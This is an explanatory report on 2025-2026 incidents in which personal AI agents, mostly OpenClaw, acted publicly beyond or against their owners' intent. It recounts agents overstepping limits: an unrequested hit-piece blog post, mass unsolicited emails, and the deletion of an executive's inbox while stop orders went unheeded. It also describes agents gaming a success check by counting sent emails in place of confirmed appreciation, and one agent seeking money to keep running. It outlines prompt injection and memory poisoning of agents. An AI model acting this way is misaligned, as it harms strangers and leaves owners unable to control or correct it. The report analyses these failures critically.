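# Incidents in which individuals' AI agents acted publicly against their owners' intent

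## What a personal AI agent is, and when it acts against its owner's intent

In February 2026 an AI agent wrote and published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code, according to his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog). This agent was a personal one, meaning software that lets a language model act through tools and accounts on behalf of one individual. That individual, who set the agent up and can stop it, is the owner (some writers prefer "operator"). Since late 2025 many people have run such agents at home or on rented servers. The agents can send messages, publish posts and edit websites without asking anyone first, and some have done so in ways their owners never requested.

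The best-known software of this kind is OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Older accounts use its earlier names, which include Clawdbot and Moltbot. It became popular in late January 2026. Within a few days, people had installed it millions of times, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### The parts of OpenClaw

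In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher who ran OpenClaw on a small computer in the office describes it as a collection of prompts, a connector and a timer. These work with a language model, which usually runs on another computer. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, notes that OpenClaw agents typically rely on an outside company's model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, and that the owner's messages, files and emails may go to that company as context. The model itself only produces text, but some of that text is a request to use a tool, which OpenClaw carries out.

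The connector is a program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the owner's machine or server. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway keeps connections open to the model and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and routes messages between them. Other parts of the software run commands, edit files and operate a web browser. The owner chooses at the start which accounts to connect, but the list can grow. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, reports that the lab's agents installed a mail program and set up their own email without anyone showing them how.

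A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw stores what the agent will need in plain text files and feeds them back to the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists these files: AGENTS.md holds operating rules, SOUL.md describes the agent's character, USER.md records the owner's preferences, MEMORY.md holds long-term facts, and a separate file for each day holds rougher notes. By default, OpenClaw cuts off a rule file at 20,000 characters when it builds the prompt, so a rule in a very long file may never reach the model.

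The agent reads SOUL.md each session and can also edit it. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent to have opinions, be "resourceful before asking", and check before any public action that nobody asked for. It also says the file is the agent's own "to evolve", though the agent should tell the user about changes. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends AGENTS.md for rules and SOUL.md for voice. It includes a prompt that has the agent rewrite its SOUL.md with strong opinions and without any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. The rule about checking before public actions could fit that description, so an owner who pasted in the prompt to get livelier conversation could lose a safeguard without noticing, although AGENTS.md has its own version of the rule.

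The agent also writes much of what it later reads. The Hugging Face researcher opened USER.md and found a "Strategic decision filter" that they had never dictated. The agent had apparently pieced it together from their work so far. In the next session, the model receives lines like that alongside whatever the owner typed.

OpenClaw also has two kinds of scheduled run, which start without a message from the owner. A cron job does a particular task at a set time, and its output can go to a chat, to another web service or, in the words of OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, "nowhere". The heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and gives the model a fixed text as if the owner had just sent it.

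OpenClaw's developers have made that fixed text much narrower. In the 7 January version, given in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the agent was instructed to read a checklist if one existed, to "consider outstanding tasks", and to check on the owner now and then during the day, which in effect invited it to look for something to do. Under the current text, in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the agent should not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, and should stay silent if nothing needs attention. The September 2026 release also reworked memory, automations and security, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). Because of these changes, today's defaults may not match what agents were running the previous winter.

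### From the timer to a published post

Take an agent whose blog is a folder on GitHub, the code-hosting site, so that uploading a file publishes it. One scheduled run might go like this:

1. The timer fires. The gateway assembles a prompt from the rule files, the recent conversation and the heartbeat text. The owner may well be asleep.
2. The model picks up a loose end from its notes, say a stranger who turned down its work the evening before, and drafts a post about it.
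3. The agent could now message the owner for permission. Whether it does so depends on how the model applies its written rules.
4. The model requests the upload command. OpenClaw could now hold the command until the owner approves it. Whether it does so depends on the owner's settings.
5. The post goes online. The agent sends the owner a report, or a code that means there is nothing to report, and the run ends.

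The owner could have had a say at two points, one much stronger than the other. At step 3, the owner's control depends entirely on how the instructions are worded. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent freely send any message or post that the user asked for, but requires it to ask before "public or outbound actions the user did not request". The same template also lets the agent "commit and push your own changes" without asking, and for a blog stored in a GitHub folder, pushing a change publishes it. A model could therefore cite the template to justify either uploading the post or holding it back. Both rules stay in the prompt because OpenClaw adds AGENTS.md again on every turn, as Bau Lab explains. A limit that the owner only typed in the chat is less secure, because OpenClaw can drop it during context compaction, when it shortens the agent's full working memory.

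The choice of model also affects how often an agent asks for permission. The Hugging Face researcher found that Claude took the initiative inside OpenClaw, whereas OpenAI's Codex kept asking about trivia, such as whether it could download a model the researcher had just told it to run. The researcher much preferred Claude. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests why an owner might drift towards a setup that asks less, because most of the questions are a nuisance and the important ones are hard to tell from the rest.

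The hold at step 4 is firmer, because the software enforces it whatever the model does. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) shows that the feature existed by 20 January 2026. But owners have to turn it on. According to the current version of *Exec approvals*, commands on the owner's own machine run without any prompt by default, which the developers call "YOLO mode". If an owner turns prompts on and then goes to bed, OpenClaw blocks the command when nobody answers. However, the owner can also list commands that never need approval, and the sample list in the documentation includes git, the standard tool for uploading to GitHub. With git on the list, the post would go out without a prompt.

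A separate setting controls where the agent's closing message goes. In January the default was the last chat service the agent had used, and now it is the owner's private messages. The setting only routes that message at step 5, after the agent has finished using its tools, so it doesn't limit what the agent can do in public.

### What counts as an incident

An act by a personal agent is an incident if an individual set the agent up and could stop it, the act reached people other than the owner, and the owner had not asked for it. This definition excludes agents that companies run or host, which are useful only for comparison. It also excludes many costly mishaps that affect only the owner. The Hugging Face researcher, for example, mentions people who spent 20 dollars overnight because of a misconfigured heartbeat.

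Whether the owner asked for what the agent did is often a matter of degree. The clearest cases are those in which the agent broke an explicit instruction. Cases are less clear when the agent went beyond its task and did something the owner had neither requested nor forbidden. They are least clear when the agent carried out an open-ended instruction in a way the owner didn't want. Such an instruction sets a goal but leaves the agent to choose the steps, targets and limits.

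In an invented example, Ines has an agent with an account on a neighbourhood forum, where it posts a message accusing the manager of the public swimming pool, by name, of lying about the reopening date. If Ines had told the agent never to post on the forum, it broke an explicit instruction. If Ines had only asked it to find out when the pool would reopen, it went beyond its task. If Ines had told it to do whatever it took to get the pool open by June, it carried out an open-ended instruction in a way Ines did not want. The post and its effect on the manager are the same in all three cases. The cases differ in how much Ines had left for the agent to decide, and the only record of that is on Ines's computer.

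Only what the owner wrote or said should count as an explicit instruction, which excludes the default rules in AGENTS.md. If Ines never opened that file, the line about asking first would still be in it, and the forum post would break that line whatever she had said. It seems wrong to count this as breaking an explicit instruction, since Ines never gave one and may not know that the file exists. If default text counted, almost every unrequested post by an OpenClaw agent would get the same grade, and readers would learn nothing about owners from the grades.

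An attack that the owner ordered is ordinary harassment with a new tool, not an incident. An act by an agent that an outsider has taken over doesn't count either, because the intent behind it is the outsider's. Both can be hard to distinguish from actual incidents.

An attack that the owner ordered looks the same in public as one the agent began on its own, because the same account publishes the same sort of prose and the order sits in a private chat. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in a database on the owner's machine, so nobody else can check them unless the owner agrees. An owner who did order an attack also has a reason to blame the agent. In the early days of Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, prompted behaviour easily passed for spontaneous behaviour. Agents filled the site with manifestos and stories about their lives, which amazed many onlookers. *Agents Unleashed* attributes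 the posts to prompts, or simply to the descriptions that owners had written in the agents' memory files.

A takeover usually starts when someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent reads them during a normal task and treats them as part of its orders. Wang and colleagues point out that such an agent can drift from its owner's goal while still appearing to reason normally. They also describe planted text that enters an agent's long-term memory and keeps influencing it after the original source is gone. An agent could read a malicious page on Monday and act on it on Thursday, and anyone who looked only at Thursday's messages would probably conclude that it had acted on its own.

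### Which evidence to trust

Platform logs are the best evidence. GitHub and Wikipedia record which account did what and when, and neither an owner nor an agent can easily alter those records afterwards. But the logs don't show who or what was operating the account. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Willison (2026) looked at the account in the matplotlib case. One clue that it ran on OpenClaw, whose mascot is a lobster, was a row of crustacean emoji on its profile. That was a sensible inference, but GitHub's log could not have confirmed it.

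Recipients' own records, such as emails, chat messages and screenshots, come next. They preserve the exact wording, and recipients have no reason to protect the owner. However, recipients may be angry, and a screenshot can omit the message that came before it.

Owners' statements rank lower, which is a problem because all three grades depend on the agent's instructions, and only the owner can say what those were. An embarrassed owner will be tempted to remember them as milder than they were. A statement is more credible if the owner also publishes the transcripts and rule files, and more credible still if the files have a dated history. OpenClaw recommends backing up the agent's files with git, which can show when each line of SOUL.md first appeared. This is still not proof, because the owner can edit the files and rewrite the history. The company that supplies the model may hold a copy of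 the prompts that the owner cannot alter, but outsiders ordinarily cannot see it.

The agent's own account of its motives is the weakest evidence, though it is easy to trust because it is fluent, specific and often contrite. The default SOUL.md includes the line "Each session, you wake up fresh." An agent asked on Friday about something it did on Tuesday has no memory of Tuesday, so the model composes a plausible explanation from a character description and whatever notes the agent made. When the Hugging Face researcher asked the agent why it had left most of its SOUL.md unchanged, it answered that it did not yet have enough experience to rewrite the foundational parts. That is the answer one would expect from a model whose prompt describes it as "becoming someone", and it may have nothing to do with why the file stayed the same. The software's log of which commands ran, and when, is better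 evidence, but it is only about as trustworthy as the person who provides it.

According to a first-person introduction on Bau Lab's page, Mira, one of the lab's agents, started out by cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The lab explains that the agents or their collaborators wrote these introductions. The story is probably true, and the emails sound unrequested. But the introduction doesn't include a date, copies of the emails or Mira's instructions, so it isn't enough to judge whether Mira acted against its owner's intent.

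## Unsolicited emails from agents with open-ended goals, December 2025 to March 2026

In Christmas week 2025, a group of AI agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers and educators. A nonprofit called Sage ran the agents as part of a project named AI Village, so they were not personal agents and the case is included only for comparison. Sage publishes its agents' logs, so anyone can trace nearly every step from the instruction to the emails. Much less information is available about the emails that individuals' agents sent to strangers over the following months.

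As Sage's Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*, each agent is a language model with its own internet-connected computer and Google account, and the agents share a group chat. They go by their models' names, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Staff usually set a new goal each week and send one to four more messages while the agents work on it.

### From the goal to Rob Pike's inbox

Binksmith gave ten agents their goal on 22 December, asking for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can", for a variety of people, by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on Sage's own site, includes the full message, which does not mention email.

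Within minutes, the agents split up the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus 4.5 would write to maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub. Haiku sent 24 emails that day and Opus sent 11.

The agents soon stopped applying the requirement about appreciation. Instead, they followed a routine they called "Law M", which meant checking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the email in the Sent folder. This confirmed that an email had been sent, but not that anyone appreciated it. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) includes a screenshot of GPT-5.2 following the routine for a note to the Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers. The subject line ended with "(no reply needed)", although the act would have counted only if the recipients had replied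 to show their appreciation.

By Christmas Day the running total was 157 acts, and the agents had received one confirmed positive reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business. These figures are approximate because they come from Claude Sonnet 4.5's day-by-day summary, which AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. The evidence on the email to Rob Pike is better, because Willison downloaded the transcripts behind the site's replay page and used a coding agent to extract the entries about Pike.

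Pike helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. He was the third person Opus emailed on Christmas Day, after Anders Hejlsberg at Microsoft at 10:14 a.m. Pacific time and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. In its note on Pike, Opus called him "a legendary figure" and listed his achievements. The published entries contain no other reason for choosing him. For its next email, Opus considered Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds, both of whom Haiku had emailed the day before. Binksmith had asked the agents for variety and warned them against all doing the same thing, but they seem to have chosen the most famous people.

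Opus found Pike's email address using a method it had learned on Christmas Eve. GitHub users can hide their email address on their profile, but every commit (a recorded change to the code) includes its author's email address. Adding ".patch" to the end of the commit's URL displays that email address. Opus did this with a commit to Go's code.

It then wrote the email through Gmail's web page, but its working sessions kept ending before it had finished. Between sessions, it left itself notes listing which boxes it had filled in and what it still had to do. It had filled in the address by 10:37, the subject by 10:39 and the six paragraphs of text by 10:42. At 10:43 it pressed send and recorded that its Sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. The entries that Willison published don't show the agent considering whether Pike would want a thank-you note from a language model. There was some reason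 to doubt that he would, since Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, describes him as a thoughtful sceptic about the excitement over such models.

### The complaints and Sage's response

Pike posted the email on Bluesky with a profane message, saying he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. He objected to the money and resources spent on AI and to what it was doing to society, and he found it galling that a machine built this way had thanked him for striving for simpler software. Van Rossum replied to the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, a JavaScript developer, asked Opus to tell the whole village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and to confirm that it had.

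These complaints probably didn't stop the agents, which most likely read them after Sage had already told them to stop. AI Digest's summary places the complaints at 10:10 a.m. Pacific time on Christmas Day, before Sage stepped in, but that is 18 minutes before Opus emailed van Rossum. The summary also quotes an agent remarking that the two complaints validate "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced on 26 December.

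Under the policy, agents should not email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents dropped the email campaigns at once and started preparing contributions to open-source projects, which the policy did not rule out but the maintainers hadn't requested either. Thirty-seven minutes later Binksmith ruled out pull requests and comments on GitHub as well, and the agents immediately stopped that work too. They spent much of the remaining time on a field guide to "consent-centric kindness". They also built a web form where people could ask for help and asked Binksmith to approve it, but got no answer that day.

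Binksmith replied publicly to Willison's article. He said that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, and that they had accounts because Sage wanted to see how well they handled real tasks, such as running a shop. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations while pursuing an earlier goal about poverty.

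That earlier episode was a fairly clear warning. In the autumn, four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, according to Tekofsky's article *What Do We Tell the Humans?* on Sage's site. Most contained false claims, for example that the charity Heifer International had adopted the agents' benefits eligibility tool, when it had turned them down. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Their failure to find real addresses was the public's main protection, and by Christmas Opus could look them up.

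Willison thinks Sage drew the wrong lesson from the autumn emails by focusing on whether they were true. In his view, an agent should not send unsolicited email to real people without human review, even if the email is accurate, because a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also criticises Sage for letting the emails go out under the name "Claude Opus 4.5", since some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

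Binksmith is probably right that each email took its recipient little time. Pike's would have taken about a minute to read. But that doesn't answer Willison's objection, which is about who decides to write. Sage has since adopted a position close to Willison's. Binksmith says its agents must now submit the recipient and content to staff before contacting anyone, unless they are replying to someone who wrote first. Staff approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Sage introduced this rule because the agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it.

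Even this system depends on the agents' cooperation. Willison at first wondered why Sage didn't cut off the agents' Google accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free email somewhere else. Sage therefore has to tell the agents to ask for approval and not to go ahead if it refuses. The rule is more like a line in an OpenClaw agent's AGENTS.md than a block that the software enforces.

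If Sage were an individual owner, the case would get the least clear of the three grades, which covers agents that carry out an open-ended instruction in a way their owner did not want. Even that grade may be generous to Sage, because its staff had asked agents with email accounts and a record of mass emailing to do as many kind acts as possible. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the "spam incident" happened without human prompting, which is true only in the sense that nobody told the agents to use email. Tekofsky also accepts that Sage could have foreseen the incident.

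### Emails from individuals' agents

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI systems can be conscious, received an email headed "A note from an unusual reader". The sender introduced itself as a Claude Sonnet model running as an autonomous agent with a lasting memory. It said that a recent paper of Shevlin's "addresses questions I actually face". After Shevlin posted about the email, more agents wrote to him with follow-up questions.

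At the time, nobody could tell whether the agent had acted on its own. Landymore pointed out in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* that a person might have prompted it to write the email. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that the agent's builder, Alexander Yue, came forward most of a month later. Yue, a student of physics and computer science at Stanford University, had written the agent himself in 306 lines of code.

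Yue had given the agent web access, a memory that lasted between sessions and limited credit to run on. He had then told it to choose its own activities and "who it will become". The agent noted that its resources would run out, began reading philosophy papers, and wrote to Shevlin and two other researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Only Shevlin replied, but the agent never read his answer, perhaps because of a software error.

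Fast Company's account of the instructions relies on Yue's word. Yue was presenting an experiment in autonomy, so he had a reason to emphasize how much the agent did unaided, although he also warned against personifying agents too much. Whether his account is complete makes little difference to the grade. If Yue asked for the email, it was not an incident, and if he didn't, the agent was using the freedom he had deliberately given it, and there is no report that he objected to the result. Yue did not specify the details of the email, but nothing suggests that it went against his intent. Shevlin was taken aback by it but interested enough to reply.

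The software developer Julien Danjou recounts a similar experience in *An AI Agent Emailed Me* (2026). An agent called Elif sent a sales pitch for a tool that scores incoming pull requests, and Danjou, whose company works in that area, asked how many customers it had. Elif answered that it had none, that it was an AI agent, and that its operator, an AI researcher in Arizona named Lee, had given it a small budget and "a mission to build something useful". Danjou found the exchange more useful than most sales emails from people.

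How to classify this incident depends on what Lee asked for, and the only direct evidence of that is the agent's own statement. If the mission was just to build something useful, Elif itself chose to look for customers by cold email. But Danjou also describes Lee as having deployed the agent to sell the product, in which case cold emails were more or less what Lee asked for. There is no account from Lee, so there is no sign that Lee objected. On the available evidence, this incident, like the email to Shevlin, doesn't qualify as an action against the owner's intent.

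A meetup in Manchester on 1 April 2026 is even harder to classify. The website of OpenClaw Manchester (2026) describes it as "organised and co-ordinated entirely by Gaskell, an OpenClaw agent", and lists a hotel and two technology companies among its sponsors. Organising the meetup must have involved contacting quite a few people. But the website is publicity for the event, and it doesn't show who approached the sponsors or what Gaskell's owners had told it to do, so there is no basis for judging whether Gaskell acted against their intent.

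Some owners do want their agents to send mass email. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp rise in messages that appear to come from a prompt to find 500 writers and video-makers and send each a customised email. Sloan, who is guessing at the prompt from the results, dislikes these more than ordinary bulk promotion because the personal touch is dishonest. None of them would be an incident, since the agent did what its owner asked. But recipients can find it hard to tell them apart from emails an agent sent on its own initiative, and Danjou wondered whether Elif had sent 500 personalised pitches the same day.

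### Why some agents sent hundreds of emails and one sent three

Yue's instruction was at least as open-ended as Sage's, but it led to only three emails. So an open-ended goal can be enough for an agent to email a stranger, but it can't fully explain a mass mailing.

Another comparison comes from AI Village itself, where Sage told the agents two weeks before the kindness goal to choose any goal they liked (AI Digest, *Each agent*, 2025). Several agents built software tools, two worked through their inboxes, and two Claude agents, one of them Opus, began writing to people about philosophy. Opus had the same kind of email account that it used at Christmas. The summary of that week contains no mass mailing, although it is also machine-written and could have omitted one.

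The goals were worded differently. The Christmas message asked for as many acts of kindness towards other people as possible within five days, and a thank-you note is one of the quickest that an agent with a Gmail account can perform. Yue's agent had no numerical target, and its credit was limited. Yue explains the agent's behaviour by saying that, with only so many sessions, each one had to be meaningful.

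Agents with open-ended goals also lack a clear finishing point. Kozobarich, who followed AI Village as an outside observer, argues in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that such agents have to construct their own signals of completion and often construct the wrong ones. The count in the Sent folder looks like one of these wrong signals. However, Kozobarich also saw agents stop too early. After repeated technical problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. This evidence suggests that an open-ended goal makes the amount of activity hard to predict, and only sometimes excessive.

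The number of emails also varied by model. During the autumn goals, four Claude agents attempted to send 300 emails, or about 75 each, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven each and o3 sent none. The agents had the same goals and the same kind of account, but these differences are not necessarily fixed properties of the models. At the time, Sage ran only one copy of each model, every copy had its own accumulated memory, and the agents read one another's messages and picked up one another's ideas. GPT-5.2 joined in the thank-you emails at Christmas.

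The model may also influence whom an agent writes to, and about what. When left to choose, Claude agents in AI Village and in Yue's experiment turned to philosophical exchanges with people. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, emailed the researcher Cameron Berg offering to help with work on AI consciousness, according to Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, which draws on a New York Times report. An agent also emailed the Oxford researcher Toby Ord seeking money to keep it running. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, offers a plausible explanation for the email to Shevlin: Claude has in effect been told to play an assistant that is curious and unsure whether it is conscious, and could just as well play a different character. Shevlin adds that models talk about consciousness because the people whose writing they learned from do. If they are right,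 the company that trained the model partly determines what an agent writes about when its owner doesn't choose the subject.

On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents to stop emailing strangers, and they did, although their goal, models and accounts had not changed. This is the strongest evidence on what caused the Christmas emails, and it suggests that the lack of a limit on emailing strangers was as much a cause as the open-ended goal. After the autumn emails, Sage could have put that limit in the message of 22 December.

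## Messages sent to owners' contacts, January and February 2026

OpenClaw began as a messaging tool. According to Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026), the developers first called it Warelay, with the subtitle "WhatsApp Relay CLI", in November 2025. A day later, its description included "send, receive, and auto-reply on WhatsApp". Around the end of January 2026, it took its present name and had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. Owners texted their agents much as they texted friends. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes a friend of the writer sitting in a home sauna, texting an assistant named Samantha while it made him an audiobook.

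An owner can give the agent its own phone number or account, or connect it to one the owner already uses. In a shared account, messages to the owner also reach the agent, and the agent's messages arrive under the owner's name. The documentation from January, when the program was still called Clawdbot, calls using a personal WhatsApp number a "fallback", but this is easier for someone trying out a new assistant at home because it doesn't require a second number.

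### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw at the end of January. He first had the agent compile a news digest and send it to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, the agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and spammed other contacts seemingly at random.

Boyd told this to Bloomberg, which published the story on 4 February under the same headline as Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) carries the full text. It includes Boyd's opinion of the software but not the wording of the messages, how long they continued, what triggered them or how he stopped them. It has no comment from his wife or any of the contacts.

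The most important missing detail is the wording of the messages. If the model composed 500 different messages, it made a long series of bad decisions. But OpenClaw sends some messages without using the model, so these could also have been 500 copies of an automatic notice, in which case the model may not have been involved.

### Replies that no model wrote

An agent that obeyed anyone who texted it would be dangerous, so OpenClaw has a gate for unknown senders, called pairing. In early February 2026, according to OpenClaw's documentation, it worked like this:

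1. Someone whom the owner has not approved sends a direct message.
2. The software replies with an eight-character code and does not process the message any further.
3. The owner can approve the code with a typed command, which lets that person talk to the agent. Otherwise the code expires after an hour.

Replying to unknown senders with a code suits an agent that has its own number, which few strangers will text. On the owner's personal number, "unknown" means anyone the owner hasn't approved for OpenClaw, including their mother, dentist and old classmates. Any of them could text the owner and get back a code that appears to come from the owner.

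The developers knew that owners worried about this. Clawdbot's docs include the question "Will Clawdbot message random contacts when I link WhatsApp?" The answer begins with "No", followed by an explanation that unknown senders only get a pairing code. An owner could reasonably conclude that contacts would receive nothing. According to the January documentation, when an owner using a personal number writes to someone, the software does not send that person a code, which "prevents spamming contacts". But a contact who writes to the owner first can still get one.

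Michael Gu, who runs Boxmining, a site about digital assets, had moved his OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had disconnected WhatsApp. *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend* (Gu, 2026) recounts that while he slept, the agent tried to restore the connection, and each text his girlfriend sent him triggered a pairing request. She woke up to a series of strange automated messages. When Gu woke up, he found a notice on Discord that read "WhatsApp pairing required."

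Gu traced this to two things left over from his earlier setup. OpenClaw's configuration file still held his WhatsApp credentials and phone number, and the gateway tries to connect to every service in that file when it starts. WhatsApp also still listed OpenClaw among his linked devices. He removed both. He doesn't explain why his girlfriend apparently got no codes earlier, when WhatsApp was the agent's main channel. Perhaps he had approved her or restricted who could write to the agent, and lost that setting in the move.

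The pairing requests count as an incident because they reached another person and Gu had not asked for them. They are hard to grade because the grades depend on how far an agent departed from its instructions, and the model had no part in the reply. Even an instruction at the top of AGENTS.md never to message his girlfriend would not have stopped her from receiving the codes.

### Whether pairing explains Boyd's flood

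On iMessage, too, OpenClaw uses pairing for direct messages by default. Some of Boyd's contacts could have received codes only because they happened to text him that day, which would make the recipients look random.

Pairing is unlikely to explain 500 messages to two people unless its limits failed, which they may have in software this new. The edit history in OpenClaw (2026) shows that by 13 January, before Boyd's trial, the documented limits were roughly one code per sender per hour and three pending requests per messaging service. At that rate, Boyd and his wife would have had to text the account every hour for more than ten days to collect 500 codes between them. Boyd began only at the end of January, and Bloomberg had the story by 4 February.

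Later fixes to OpenClaw point to other ways an agent could flood someone with messages. One, *fix(imessage): dedupe reflected self-chat duplicates (#38440)*, deals with messages that iMessage reflects back into a chat the owner has with their own account. If the software mistakes the agent's own message for a new one from the owner, the agent replies, that reply is reflected too, and the loop can continue until someone stops it. Such a loop could produce 500 messages within hours, though it would explain the messages to Boyd better than those to his wife.

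Another possible cause is a backlog of old messages. OpenClaw's documentation from June 2026 describes bursts of old iMessages arriving at once, which the software now suppresses. An agent that treated them as new could have replied to many people who weren't expecting it. According to the changelog in OpenClaw (2026), the developers also fixed a fault that let output from the heartbeat, the timer that wakes the agent, leak into direct messages. But the heartbeat runs every half hour by default, so sending 500 messages this way would have taken more than ten days.

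None of these repairs mentions Boyd. The model could also have written the messages after misreading a task. The cause of the best-known message flood from a personal agent is therefore unknown, and will remain so unless Boyd publishes the messages or the software's log.

### How Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction

The other famous OpenClaw mishap of that month is much better documented. It happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs (and a different person from Alexander Yue, whose agent emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin). The agent harmed only her own mailbox, so the mishap does not count as an incident in this report. But it shows how an agent can lose an instruction that its owner gave clearly, which can also happen to an agent with access to a blog or an address book.

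Yue had asked her agent to go through her email and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and in her account, quoted by Willison, the agent "lost my original instruction".

A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the owner's messages, the agent's replies and the results of every command all count toward that limit. When the conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a short summary, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains. Yue's instruction came before the long lists of emails, so it was presumably in the part that OpenClaw condensed. The summary seems to have kept the job of clearing the inbox but dropped the condition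 that she approve it first.

Weeks of testing gave her no warning because the test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so compaction never started. According to The Daily Star, other users have reported on GitHub that their agents lost days of context through compaction without any notice.

Yue's screenshots show the agent running one deletion command after another. The comment on one command begins "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed all the processes. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

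Yue's stop messages probably failed because OpenClaw triggers an emergency stop only when a message consists entirely of one phrase from a set list. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she posted about the episode on a Sunday, which was 22 February. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that" to the list, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). A draft of the entry in OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) gives the purpose as catching emergency stop messages more reliably. Neither text names Yue, but the new phrases match hers so closely that her post very likely prompted the change.

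If so, the software treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as an ordinary message, which has no effect until the model processes it. Two of her three orders to stop would now work. The third, "Stop don't do anything", is still not among the phrases in the release notes, and an owner whose email is being deleted is unlikely to look up which phrases work.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," and apologised. This is weak evidence about what was in the context window while the agent was deleting emails, because Yue had restated the instruction in her question and the model could have given that answer without remembering it. The reply therefore doesn't rule out her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction. The summary that OpenClaw produced during compaction would show whether it had, but Yue's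 posts don't include it. James Li, an actuary who discusses the case in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, makes the general point that the audit trail is limited and that reconstructing what the agent did, and why, was not straightforward.

Li also calls the deletion irreversible, which is probably too strong. The agent's commands and its apology refer to trashing and archiving, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days.

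Even if Yue is right about compaction, it explains only part of what happened. The software dropped the condition and failed to recognise the orders to stop, but the model chose to trash everything in the inbox before a certain date, which would have been drastic even without an order to wait. OpenClaw's approval prompts, which are off by default, could have held each command until Yue approved it.

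The agent reported saving a new rule to its memory, requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. Compaction would not erase the rule there, but the model could still fail to follow it.

### A dating profile and an insurance dispute

In two other cases from these weeks, the main cause seems to have been how the model interpreted its owner's words. There is fairly good evidence for one case but only a single post for the other.

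Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student and startup founder in California, wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. One of the platforms it joined was MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on behalf of their owners. The agent wrote him a profile and began screening potential dates. The profile described Luo as someone who would hear about your problem, code an AI tool to solve it, and then offer you a late-night ride to see the city lit up.

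Luo confirmed this to the news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Star's *Hot bots* (2026). He said he had not expected the agent to look for a partner without his direction. This is one of the least clear kinds of incident, because "other platforms" is open-ended and a dating site for agents is a platform. A person given the same instruction would probably have guessed that they should discuss a dating profile with him first. Luo is the only source for the instruction, but he had little to gain by inventing it, and it doesn't make him look especially careful.

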